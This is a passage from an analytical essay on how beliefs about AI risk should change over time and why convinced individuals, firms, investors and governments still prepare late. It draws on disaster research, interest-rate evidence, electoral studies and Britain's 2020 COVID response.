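People can also correctly predict that they will grow more worried without having made any mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. She knows that if there is none, a sign after one mile will tell her so. If there is a waterfall, she thinks there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign after a mile and raise her estimated risk of death to 10%.

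The same numbers can describe a view of AI. Suppose someone gives advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does and none if it doesn't:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%.

Her credence is 8% now and will be 10% once the AI exists. She can foresee the rise but has no reason to make it early, because the 20% chance of her credence dropping to zero exactly offsets it. The 80% chance of the rise is also the highest the limit allows, since 10% is 1.25 times 8%, and 1/1.25 is 80%. If she jumps to 50% when the AI arrives, her credence has grown more than sixfold, which she should have given at most a 16% chance. Unless the AI has shown her something she didn't expect, she probably never took the 10% seriously.

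The passenger's worry rises only because she can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until she is close. If a big one were audible from a mile away, silence would reassure her before she arrived. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how much warning AI will give. In general he expects evidence to move people towards whatever they already think likely, so a sceptic should usually expect to grow calmer. Readers of the essay pointed out exceptions, such as someone who thinks AI will probably stall but will be fatal if it doesn't. She will grow more worried with every year that it doesn't stall.

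### How far real beliefs follow the rule

The rule also limits how often beliefs can swing. One reader calculated that someone at 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of rising to 30% and falling back ten times. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a consistent reasoner, total movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Ten of these round trips between 20% and 30% add up to 0.2 of movement, which is more than the initial uncertainty of 0.16, yet they leave that uncertainty unchanged.

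Ordinary people fail this test by a wide margin. *How Much Can I Make* (Brown and Chan, 2025) tracked people's earnings expectations in a nationally representative survey. Their beliefs moved about five times as much as their uncertainty fell, and simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the gap. People who suddenly worry about AI after a product launch may therefore be changing their minds the same way they do about other beliefs, including those about their own wages.

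Carlsmith admits that his own worry varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part they are thinking of. Carlsmith also imagines someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then corrects herself to one in 10⁴⁰. Her credence has grown ten-billion-fold in a second, but it would be silly to accuse her of ignoring overwhelming evidence, because she never had a considered view of how her number might change.

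So the rule is more useful for checking a current estimate than for deciding whether to resist a later change. Someone who put the probability at one in five million last year and now finds 20% reasonable might hesitate to update because she once thought such a change almost impossible. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and updating, since the old estimate may simply have been wrong.

### Whether calm is evidence

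Carlsmith used to treat his lack of fear as a reason to doubt the argument. He still thinks gut-level belief can be an important signal, but he now gives it less weight on this subject. People know they will die, yet a diagnosis can still change how they live, and their earlier calm wasn't evidence that they were immortal. Grace makes a similar point about the Second World War, which was abstract in 1935 only because it hadn't happened yet.

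A feeling is evidence about a forecast only when the person would probably feel differently if the forecast were false. The programmer's calm is mostly not evidence, because her office would look the same this year whether or not AI was about to transform her profession. But it may be some evidence if she has lived through several announced software revolutions that changed little, since her calm then partly reflects how such announcements tend to turn out.

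Unease about an argument can be more informative than calm about an event. The forecaster Nuño Sempere says he feels uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and wants to give weight to that feeling as well as to the reasons he can find for it. One reason is that long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts can go wrong even if every step sounds right. Another is that people who find the danger plausible spend years improving the arguments for it, while people who find it absurd work on other things, so the published case looks stronger than it would if both sides had worked equally hard.

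Sempere concedes that he may be rationalising, and despite his unease he still takes the risk seriously. He gives a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI will be feasible by 2070 and about a 10% chance of catastrophe. If all of that risk comes from such systems, his estimates imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once they are feasible, around three times what Carlsmith's report implied for a similar condition.

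Future feelings need the same scrutiny as present ones. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith says it is a judgement call whether AI is a similar case. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and says he would also have to listen if that future self were less afraid.

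### Worry that spreads from person to person

Another reason to distrust a feeling is that it may come from other people. Sempere notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and takes this as a sign of social pressure. He argues that removing people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt a group's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. However, newcomers also meet many people who build AI, and may learn something from them.

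*Polarization is not standard Bayesian* describes how people who sort themselves into like-minded groups shift their beliefs in directions anyone could have predicted. This breaks the rule that your credence today should equal your expected future credence. Suppose the programmer is moving to San Francisco and expects to be frightened of AI within a year. Carlsmith's argument implies that she should be frightened now only if she thinks her new friends' fear responds to evidence. Calm can spread in the same way through an office where nobody mentions AI.

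*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025 by a long-standing member of the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, suggests that members confirm and amplify one another's alarm. The essay traces this to distress in early childhood, a theory its writer admits would be hard to disprove. Its practical argument is stronger. Alarm helps people trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm leaves them exhausted as well as trapped. The writer proposes that the community reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 feels basically the same as 2025. One reply objects that most people with short forecasts expected the critical years to be around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would refute few of their forecasts.

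### The cost of feeling it

Even an accurate feeling may not be worth having. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student's reply to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what happened when he came to feel two things he had long accepted, that he would die one day and that AI might cause a catastrophe. He became depressed, lost motivation for work, postponed exams, thought less clearly and ran his university group badly. He also examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and thinks they improved somewhat. Overall, he judged the change to be bad both for himself and for the good he could do.

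This is one person's account, and the two realisations came at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from the one about AI. The student lists reasons why others might fare better. He had a history of obsessive rumination and was having other difficulties at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. A commenter replied that he knew of other people whose mental health had suffered badly from pessimism about AI.

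Carlsmith had warned in his essay that making a catastrophe vivid isn't always productive. He told the student that whether such feelings are accurate and how to handle them in practice are separate questions, and that both matter. In a later essay, *Fake thinking and real thinking*, he adds that vivid, first-hand thinking takes more effort than relying on conclusions already reached, and is most worthwhile when the subject is difficult and the stakes are high.

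### Jack Clark and the graph

AI progress can also surprise people who work on it every day. In a May 2026 lecture at Oxford, which he published as *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark showed a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on more than 40 tests. He said other people see lines going up, but he feels "a sense of vertigo" because he knows what lies behind them.

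Clark was on paternity leave from November 2025 until late February 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while he was away. He tried it between nappy changes and knew it was good, but he "hadn't intuited" how much it had changed the company. When he returned, some colleagues had stopped writing code and spent their time assigning work to the model and checking the results.

Clark's experience is a weaker case of predictable updating than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith was surprised by something he had forecast. Clark doesn't mention having forecast how his colleagues would work, and he couldn't watch them from home. He had judged the model's ability correctly but missed its effect on an organisation. People who know AI only from charts will probably miss such effects too, since even a co-founder with the model on his own computer did.

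Clark wants people to plan for such changes before they arrive, and contrasts this with governments that acted too late on COVID-19. He tries this by writing dated predictions about his own life. For example, he expects to make massive changes to his career by April 2027, mostly through conversations with an AI.

Anthropic sells the technology that Clark describes, and people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to buy it or invest in it. Some critics regard the company's alarming statements as advertising. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) cites the computer scientist Cal Newport's suggestion that the company had earned a Nobel Prize in marketing. Clark also told his audience that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it. That doesn't fit well with a sales pitch, although it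 commits Anthropic to nothing while no such agreement exists. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic too, to help design the character of its Claude models, but he wrote his essay while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

### Remembering the forecast when it matters

The slogan "feel the AGI" is about salience, according to one answer in *What is the best / most proper definition of "Feeling the AGI"*, a LessWrong discussion, although it seems to ask for an emotion. By this definition, a person feels the AGI if the forecast comes to mind unprompted whenever it bears on a decision. An economist does not feel the AGI if they agree, when reminded, that AI will probably transform the world, but keep publishing papers that assume it won't.

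Another contributor sets a much more demanding test, under which a person must imagine sufficiently drastic consequences, such as trillions of autonomous AI agents covering the Earth with factories. Economists who expect AGI to raise growth by less than 50 percentage points would fail it. This makes feeling the AGI depend on agreeing with one contested forecast, so a person who expects slow adoption and has planned carefully for it would also fail.

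Making a forecast salient takes less than making someone feel it, and may avoid much of the harm that the student described. The programmer needs to think of AI, but not fear it, before she signs a mortgage or chooses a pension, and a line on a checklist could remind her. The student apparently managed without a checklist, since he was good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel.

But a reminder can't correct an estimate that is too low. If the programmer always remembers that she put the risk at 18%, but would put it at 42% on meeting the AI, she will plan for the wrong risk every time. Carlsmith's exercise of imagining the evidence up close could help her set the estimate, and she would need to do it only occasionally.

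Someone whose feelings had caught up with a forecast would still have to know what to do about it. Carlsmith ends his essay with the scene in *Schindler's List* in which Oskar Schindler weeps over the car he kept, because selling it would have saved ten more people. One reader replied that Schindler had a concrete way to save lives with money, and asked which of the people who had changed their minds about AI had done anything differently as a result.

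## Why convinced people, firms and investors still do not prepare

Disaster researchers have studied for decades why people who believe they are in danger may do little about it. Households on flood plains and near earthquake faults get official advice on what to store and where to go, but most studies find them ill-prepared, according to *Comparing spousal agreement on perceived responsibility for household natural hazard preparedness*. A programmer who expects AI to transform her profession doesn't even have comparable advice on how to prepare.

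### The risk perception paradox

A 2013 review of research on floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides found that people who take a hazard seriously often don't prepare for it, and called this the risk perception paradox. Personal experience of a disaster and trust in authorities had the largest effects on how people saw a risk, while age, education and income mattered less.

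*Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?* summarises three explanations for why people who recognise a risk do not prepare for it. Some accept the risk because they value what comes with it, such as a house by the river. Others feel unable to do anything and leave the problem to someone else. Others lack the money or skills to prepare. Trust can encourage people to rely on someone else. A family that trusts the agency maintaining the dike has less reason to spend money protecting its own cellar, even if the same agency has convinced the family that a flood is likely.

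The paradox doesn't hold everywhere. *Earthquake preparedness in female students* cites research in which students who saw more risk were better prepared. Surveys taken at one moment may also hide some of the effect of worry. Someone who raised her electrical sockets and bought insurance because she feared floods might now tell an interviewer that her risk is low, and she would count as prepared but unworried.

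### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain when frightening health messages change behaviour. In the theory's later form, people judge a threat by how severe and how likely it is. They judge their ability to cope by whether a response would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy), and what they would have to give up to do so. They protect themselves only if the threat seems serious and the response seems worthwhile. If the threat seems serious but nothing seems likely to help, they tend to deal with their fear rather than the threat, through denial, wishful thinking or fatalism.

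A lack of effective options may explain much of why convinced people do not prepare. A better earthquake forecast only worries a tenant who can't bolt her building to its foundations. One remedy would be to give people something effective to do. In *The difficult path from perception to precautionary action*, a German study of flood protection along the Danube and its tributaries, local communities and citizens' groups helped to model the plans. The researchers concluded that such participation can help close the gap between perception and action.

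For the programmer, judging the threat is only half of the problem. The entries in this table are inferences about her case.

| Step | When it would help | Cost if AI progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Save more | She loses income, and money keeps its value | Postponed spending |
| Take a smaller mortgage | She loses income | A smaller home |
| Learn to use AI at work | Employers keep people who use it well | Some hours each week |
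| Retrain for another profession | The new skill outlasts the old one | Fees and lost earnings |
| Buy shares in AI companies | The profits go to the companies she chose | Possibly much of the investment |

Savings have the clearest response efficacy, because they pay the bills whichever skills lose their value, but they build up slowly. If she saves 10% of her take-home pay for two years, she will have enough to live on for a little under three months. Retraining could protect her for much longer, but only if she can tell which skills AI will be slow to acquire, and she can't learn that from past training programmes. So she may rate the threat as high as any forecaster does and still not know of a step she is confident would work.

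### What workers say they will do

American workers already see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, based on a survey of about 25,000 workers in six waves up to March 2026. Yet they found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations.

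People who used AI at work for ten more hours a week also put their chance of losing their job to it 3.2 points higher, even when compared with people in similar occupations. This is more consistent with people learning to feel a forecast through experience than with people getting used to AI, although workers who fear losing their jobs may also use AI more to keep up.

The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year, although fear of losing a job normally gives people a reason to save. The estimate adjusts for income, age and other differences. It comes from surveys in December 2024 and December 2025, each part of a panel of about 1,300 US household heads.

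These workers may have been short of money already. In the 2025 survey, 35% of those who could afford less than they could a year earlier expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much as before. The survey also counted saving separately from investing, so a worker who moved money from a savings account into shares would appear to be saving less. The results also don't show what people with short AI timelines do, because someone can fear for her job without expecting AI to advance quickly. No published survey appears to have sorted people by their timelines and compared how they save, train or plan.

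*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a changed belief changes plans. In mid-2024, the researchers told some full-time employees in the United States and Japan that AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others 47%. People in both countries revised their own estimates. Those in Japan who raised their estimates became more willing to use AI at work, but the Americans did not become more willing to use it or learn about it.

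Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, interprets the American result as scepticism. It also puts private use of AI in the United States at 69%, higher than in Japan, so many Americans may already have been as willing as they were going to be. The experiment measured only intentions and gave no date for the job losses. Hearing that half of all jobs may disappear at an unknown time gives people little idea of how to keep their own.

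Many workers may not think they need to do much to prepare. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that workers mostly expect AI to restructure jobs over the long term rather than eliminate human labour on a large scale. A programmer who believes that will sooner learn to use AI than leave programming.

### What firms do

PYMNTS's *Retraining Emerges as Leading Response to AI Job Disruption* reports that 47% of chief financial officers expect AI to reduce jobs and 50% expect it to create new roles. It also finds that employers have not yet settled on clear strategies for helping workers adjust. Employers may be failing to act, or they may be dividing the costs in a way that is reasonable for the firm. A firm that expects to need fewer programmers can slow its hiring later, whereas retraining costs money now and mainly benefits workers who may leave.

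Firms that build AI have committed far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025 (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Reuters). Bonds have to be repaid, so this is much stronger evidence of belief than a survey answer. But it is evidence that these firms believe data centres will earn back their cost, which could happen without any upheaval in the wider economy.

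### Interest rates as a test of belief

Investors act on forecasts for a living, and their trades leave a public record. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to infer what investors believe about AI. An extra dollar in twenty years is of little use to someone who expects to be far richer by then, and of no use to someone who expects humanity to be extinct. Both would want to save less and borrow more now, and if enough people do this, real interest rates rise.

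In the simplest version of the argument, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, and ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer money now to money later, including any yearly chance that they won't be alive to spend it. σ (sigma) measures how readily people shift spending between years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%, close to the usual level in rich countries. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the rate is 31%.

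Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a 2023 post, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it.

The rate of 31% applies only if investors are certain, and uncertainty makes it much lower. Suppose they see a 50% chance that growth will jump to 30% in ten years and a 50% chance that it will stay at 1%. If growth jumps, they will be about two hundred times richer in thirty years and will hardly care about an extra dollar. They will therefore pay only about half as much today for a bond that pays one dollar in thirty years as they would if they were sure growth would stay at 1%. Halving the bond's price adds ln(2)/30, or 2.3 percentage points, to its yearly return, so the real rate would be 4.3% rather than 31%. A 20% chance of the jump would add only 0.7 points.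 A chance of extinction has the same effect, because nobody would be left to collect the dollar.

The economists Wachter and Wachter also find a small effect on interest rates. In their model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year but is very risky, and the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors could therefore take transformative AI seriously without interest rates looking unusually high.

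### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues allow for a related exception. If AI creates new goods that people want badly, such as a treatment for ageing, an extra dollar could be worth as much to a rich person in 2046 as it is today, so she would have no reason to save less. The same could happen if people care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours'. In both cases, the risk of extinction should still raise rates.

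An average growth rate also doesn't show who receives the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect the owners of wealth to control the AI systems that replace human labour. These households save more to own a larger share of wealth, even at a poor return. Interest rates still rise in the model, but the programmer's best response to a short timeline could be to save more.

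Whether her twenty-year mortgage contradicts her forecast also depends on which outcome she expects. If AI makes everyone rich, the repayments will be trivial, and if it causes extinction, the debt will not matter. A fixed-rate loan is therefore a sensible choice for someone who expects either outcome, but it is dangerous if AI takes her job and the gains go to other people.

### What rates have done

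Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote. In August 2026 the thirty-year US real yield was around 3%, near an eighteen-year high, according to Robertson. In the example above, where the normal rate is 2%, a yield of 3% would correspond to roughly a one-in-four chance of explosive growth or extinction. But yields also rise for other reasons.

Real yields may rise because AI companies are borrowing so much, even if investors don't expect AI to change the world. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) summarises a study by the research office AMRO of 14 bond issues by five technology companies. On the days the companies announced them, ten-year real yields rose by about 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than on other days. Lenders may want a better return for absorbing so much long-term debt.

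Government borrowing could also explain high long-term yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) points to a week in November when AI shares fell sharply. Two-year and ten-year yields dropped, but the yield for the decade starting ten years from now did not, and he concludes that deficits are keeping it high. One week is weak evidence, especially because fears of Federal Reserve rate increases were also pushing yields up that month, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

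A better test is to look at many pieces of AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

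Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) reach a compatible result in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* They estimate the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but their four estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points over the days around AI news. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

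Investors evidently respond to AI news, but it is harder to work out what they believe. In the simplest model, Andrews and Farboodi's result would mean that each release lowered the consumption growth investors expect by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to so much that Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. Investors may expect AI to enrich people who save most of what they gain, or to hurt the workers whose savings are in safe bonds. A third proposal is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases.

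The interest-rate test therefore can't yet distinguish investors who doubt the forecast from those who believe it and expect the gains to be unequal. An investor who is sure that markets are wrong can bet on higher long-term rates, but she may have to carry losses for years before other investors agree with her, and her winnings would be worth little to her if she is right about extinction.

### When waiting is rational

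Someone can believe a forecast, feel it and still be right to do nothing yet. Suppose the programmer is considering a course that costs $10,000. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the new skill will keep its value, in which case the course will earn her an extra $30,000, and otherwise nothing. Enrolling today is worth $5,000 on average. But in a year she will know whether the skill is safe, and waiting until then would reduce the extra earnings to $26,000. If she waits and enrols only if the skill is safe, she has a 50% chance of making $16,000 after paying for the course, which is worth $8,000 on average.

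In general, waiting is better when

p × D < (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the course will prove useful, D is what the delay costs her if it does, and C is the money she saves by not enrolling if it doesn't. Here the left side is $2,000 and the right side is $5,000.

Waiting makes most sense when she can't tell which way her profession will change, because p is then low for any particular course. It also makes sense when a step is hard to undo. If she leaves programming and AI progress stalls, she may not get her old job back, so C is large. She has little reason to delay a step she can easily reverse, such as trying an AI tool for a month. Waiting also makes sense only if D is small, meaning she can still act later without much difficulty.

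Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole societies. Chow and colleagues cite a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that if a technology might cause a disaster and its adoption can't be reversed, society should adopt it gradually and see what happens. This is an argument for slowing the technology down, so it doesn't justify letting AI spread at full speed and waiting to prepare for the consequences.

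### When lead times make waiting costly

Some preparations work only if people start them early. In the United States, a federal flood insurance policy usually takes effect 30 days after purchase, so a homeowner who waits for the storm warning is too late. Savings take years to build. A firm that stops hiring junior programmers in 2026 can't train senior ones in a month if it finds in 2031 that it still needs them.

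Exponential growth makes it easy to wait too long. Suppose that the programmer's job will be at risk when AI reaches a time horizon of H, that horizons double every T months, and that her preparation takes L months. She then has to start when the horizon is only

H / 2^(L/T).

If H is a working month of 160 hours, the doubling time is four months and her course takes a year, she has to start when AI's horizon reaches 20 hours. At that point AI can only do tasks an eighth as long as the ones she fears, so waiting will still seem reasonable. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about a 40-hour work week. If she started now, she would have eight months left and would finish the course four months late.

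That calculation depends on her choice of H, and METR's tasks are easier for AI than most real work. If real work trails the tests by the 33-fold gap that Naam found, she has about five more doublings, or another twenty months, and can wait a little over a year before starting. Her start date is therefore uncertain by more than the length of the course. She could reduce that uncertainty by deciding now what would make her enrol, such as an AI system completing one of her own week-long projects without help, and testing each new model against that criterion.

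A trigger like this works less well if everyone chooses the same one. If programmers all wait for the first mass layoffs, they will apply for the same courses and remaining jobs at once, and many may try to sell their homes in the same cities. Each will lose more by waiting than if she had been the only one to wait. Unemployment insurance would spread the loss, but it has to exist before the layoffs start, and no programmer can set it up by herself.

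## Why governments prepare late

Governments often put off preparing even when they accept a warning. One explanation is electoral, since a minister who pays for a flood wall may be out of office before it is needed.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this explanation on five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. For nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, they compared the vote with what the federal government had spent there on disasters over the previous three years. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning. In simplified form, their model was

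vote = county + year + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote,

where "vote" is the percentage won by the president's party. The county and year terms remove lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections, so the estimates depend on how spending changed within each county. Both kinds of spending enter as logarithms of dollars per person.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at roughly $27,000 a vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the top of the 95% confidence interval for its effect is about a seventh of the estimate for relief.

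Yet preparedness spending saved a lot of money. Counties where it had been 1% higher over the previous two election cycles suffered 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so each extra dollar saved

(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

within four years. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 once they add the savings in later cycles, allowing for interest and wear. These figures are less exact than they look. The standard error puts the four-year saving anywhere between about $1.60 and $13, and the next dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

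Federal spending shifted toward relief, which won votes. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, or 1 cent excluding a firefighting programme aimed mainly at terrorism.

Disaster relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore prefer cheques to public works, whether the work comes before or after a disaster. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparation that arrived as a cheque. The simplest version of the theory that voters are short-sighted doesn't fit the data, because relief spent two or three years before an election won about as many votes as relief in the final year. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that a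 president had started and finished within one term, so confusion about who deserved the credit can't be the main reason preparedness won so little support.

### Whether voters oppose prevention

What voters want may differ from what they reward in elections. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. When asked to choose between disaster prevention and relief, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority still wanted more prevention when it meant higher taxes. Many respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures.

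Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear that anyone has done it. A relief effort follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas a new drainage channel may get no coverage. Politicians also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research in which legislators typically thought the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise her prevention work, so she may never learn that her voters value it.

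If Gilens and colleagues are right, publicity would help more than persuasion. But their respondents were thinking about floods, fires and epidemics, which everyone has seen on the news. Support may be weaker for preparing for something that has never happened. Concern can also fade after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The later survey asked for one priority instead of two, which exaggerates the fall.

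### The gap between warning and response

Elections can't explain every late response. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi in the capital and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize a cache of weapons. His superiors took the message seriously enough to have him brief Rwanda's president and three Western ambassadors, but they forbade the raid because it went beyond his mandate. Peacekeepers had recently died in Somalia after their mission grew more aggressive, and his superiors didn't want that to happen again. The genocide began in April and killed more than half a million people.

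Researchers on conflict prevention call governments' failure to act on warnings the warning-response gap. Alexander George and Jane Holl argued in a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict that governments often have enough warning, and that better intelligence alone won't make them act. A leader who takes a warning seriously has to choose between options with serious drawbacks while the danger is still uncertain, so she has a motive to wait for more information.

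Officials who act on warnings will usually look foolish. Suppose a government receives twenty independent warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true, and the potential harm is large enough to justify acting on all of them. On average, nineteen of the disasters would not have happened anyway. If the government prevents the twentieth, that warning will look like a false alarm too. In 2010, Christoph Meyer and colleagues recast the problem as one of persuasion. They also point to the opposite bias in later inquiries, where the one warning that came true stands out from all the others officials had to weigh at the time.

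### Britain in early 2020

COVID-19 is a good test of whether governments act late because they misread exponential growth, since cases were doubling every few days. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, the retired judge Heather Hallett called Britain's response "too little, too late" and described February 2020 as "a lost month". By then, scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and that official figures greatly understated serious illness there. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired none of that month's emergency meetings, and government activity slowed over a school holiday, as Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) notes.

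On 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it announced a lockdown. RNZ (2025) reported that Hallett accepted modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had introduced voluntary measures before 16 March, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

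Some of this delay did come from misreading the growth. On 16 March the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, thought cases were doubling every five to six days, which implies roughly a sixfold rise over two weeks. A week later it put the doubling time for intensive-care patients at three to four days, which implies roughly a sixteenfold rise over the same period. The scientists understood compounding, but their data were about a week old and covered few of the people infected, so they used the wrong doubling time and thought Britain was at an earlier stage of the epidemic than it was.

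Ministers were calm in February for a different reason. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that they believed the country was ready, partly because of "misleading assurances" from the health department. They were like the family that trusts the agency maintaining the dike. Britain had a pandemic plan, but it was for influenza and assumed that the government could manage the disease's effects without stopping its spread.

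By mid-March the drawbacks of acting had become a bigger reason for delay. A lockdown would close much of the economy, and officials worried that people would tire of it. SAGE also expected that completely suppressing the first wave would lead to a second, possibly in winter, when hospitals are busiest. These were serious reasons to hesitate, but hesitating required confidence that hospitals could cope in the meantime.

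Law caused little of Britain's delay, because ministers could use a 1984 public health act and had regulations in force within three days of the announcement. Law mattered more in the United States. The federal test kits sent out in early February were faulty, and until 29 February regulators required qualified laboratories to get authorisation before using their own tests. The attributions in this table are judgements, because several causes usually acted together.

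| Delay in 2020 | Main cause | Would better estimates of growth have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, February | Belief that the country was ready | Partly |
| Britain, early March | Old data and a doubling time that was too long | Yes |
| Britain, 16–23 March | Cost, and fear of a second wave | Partly |
| Britain, 23–26 March | Making the regulations | No |
| US laboratory tests, February | Approval rules | No |

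The 48% figure is a modelled estimate and depends on how much people had already changed their behaviour. A 48% cut corresponds to infections doubling about once in the week before lockdown. If they had doubled every three to four days, they would have doubled about twice that week, and the cut would have been closer to 75%. Growth was presumably slower because people were already seeing less of each other after 16 March.

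### What officials expect of AI

Surveys suggest that many policymakers expect AI to have large effects but don't expect to deal with it themselves. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Between 2025 and 2050, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their community and 17% expected it to add them. Yet 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and only 30% felt informed enough to make them.

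These answers may be consistent. An official can expect job losses in 2045 and have nothing to decide in 2024, and she may think the decision belongs to the state or federal government. But if officials at every level think this way, nobody will prepare. The survey also found that 76% favoured retraining programmes, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves. The officials' answers are now more than three years old, and a single product launch may have changed their attitudes considerably.

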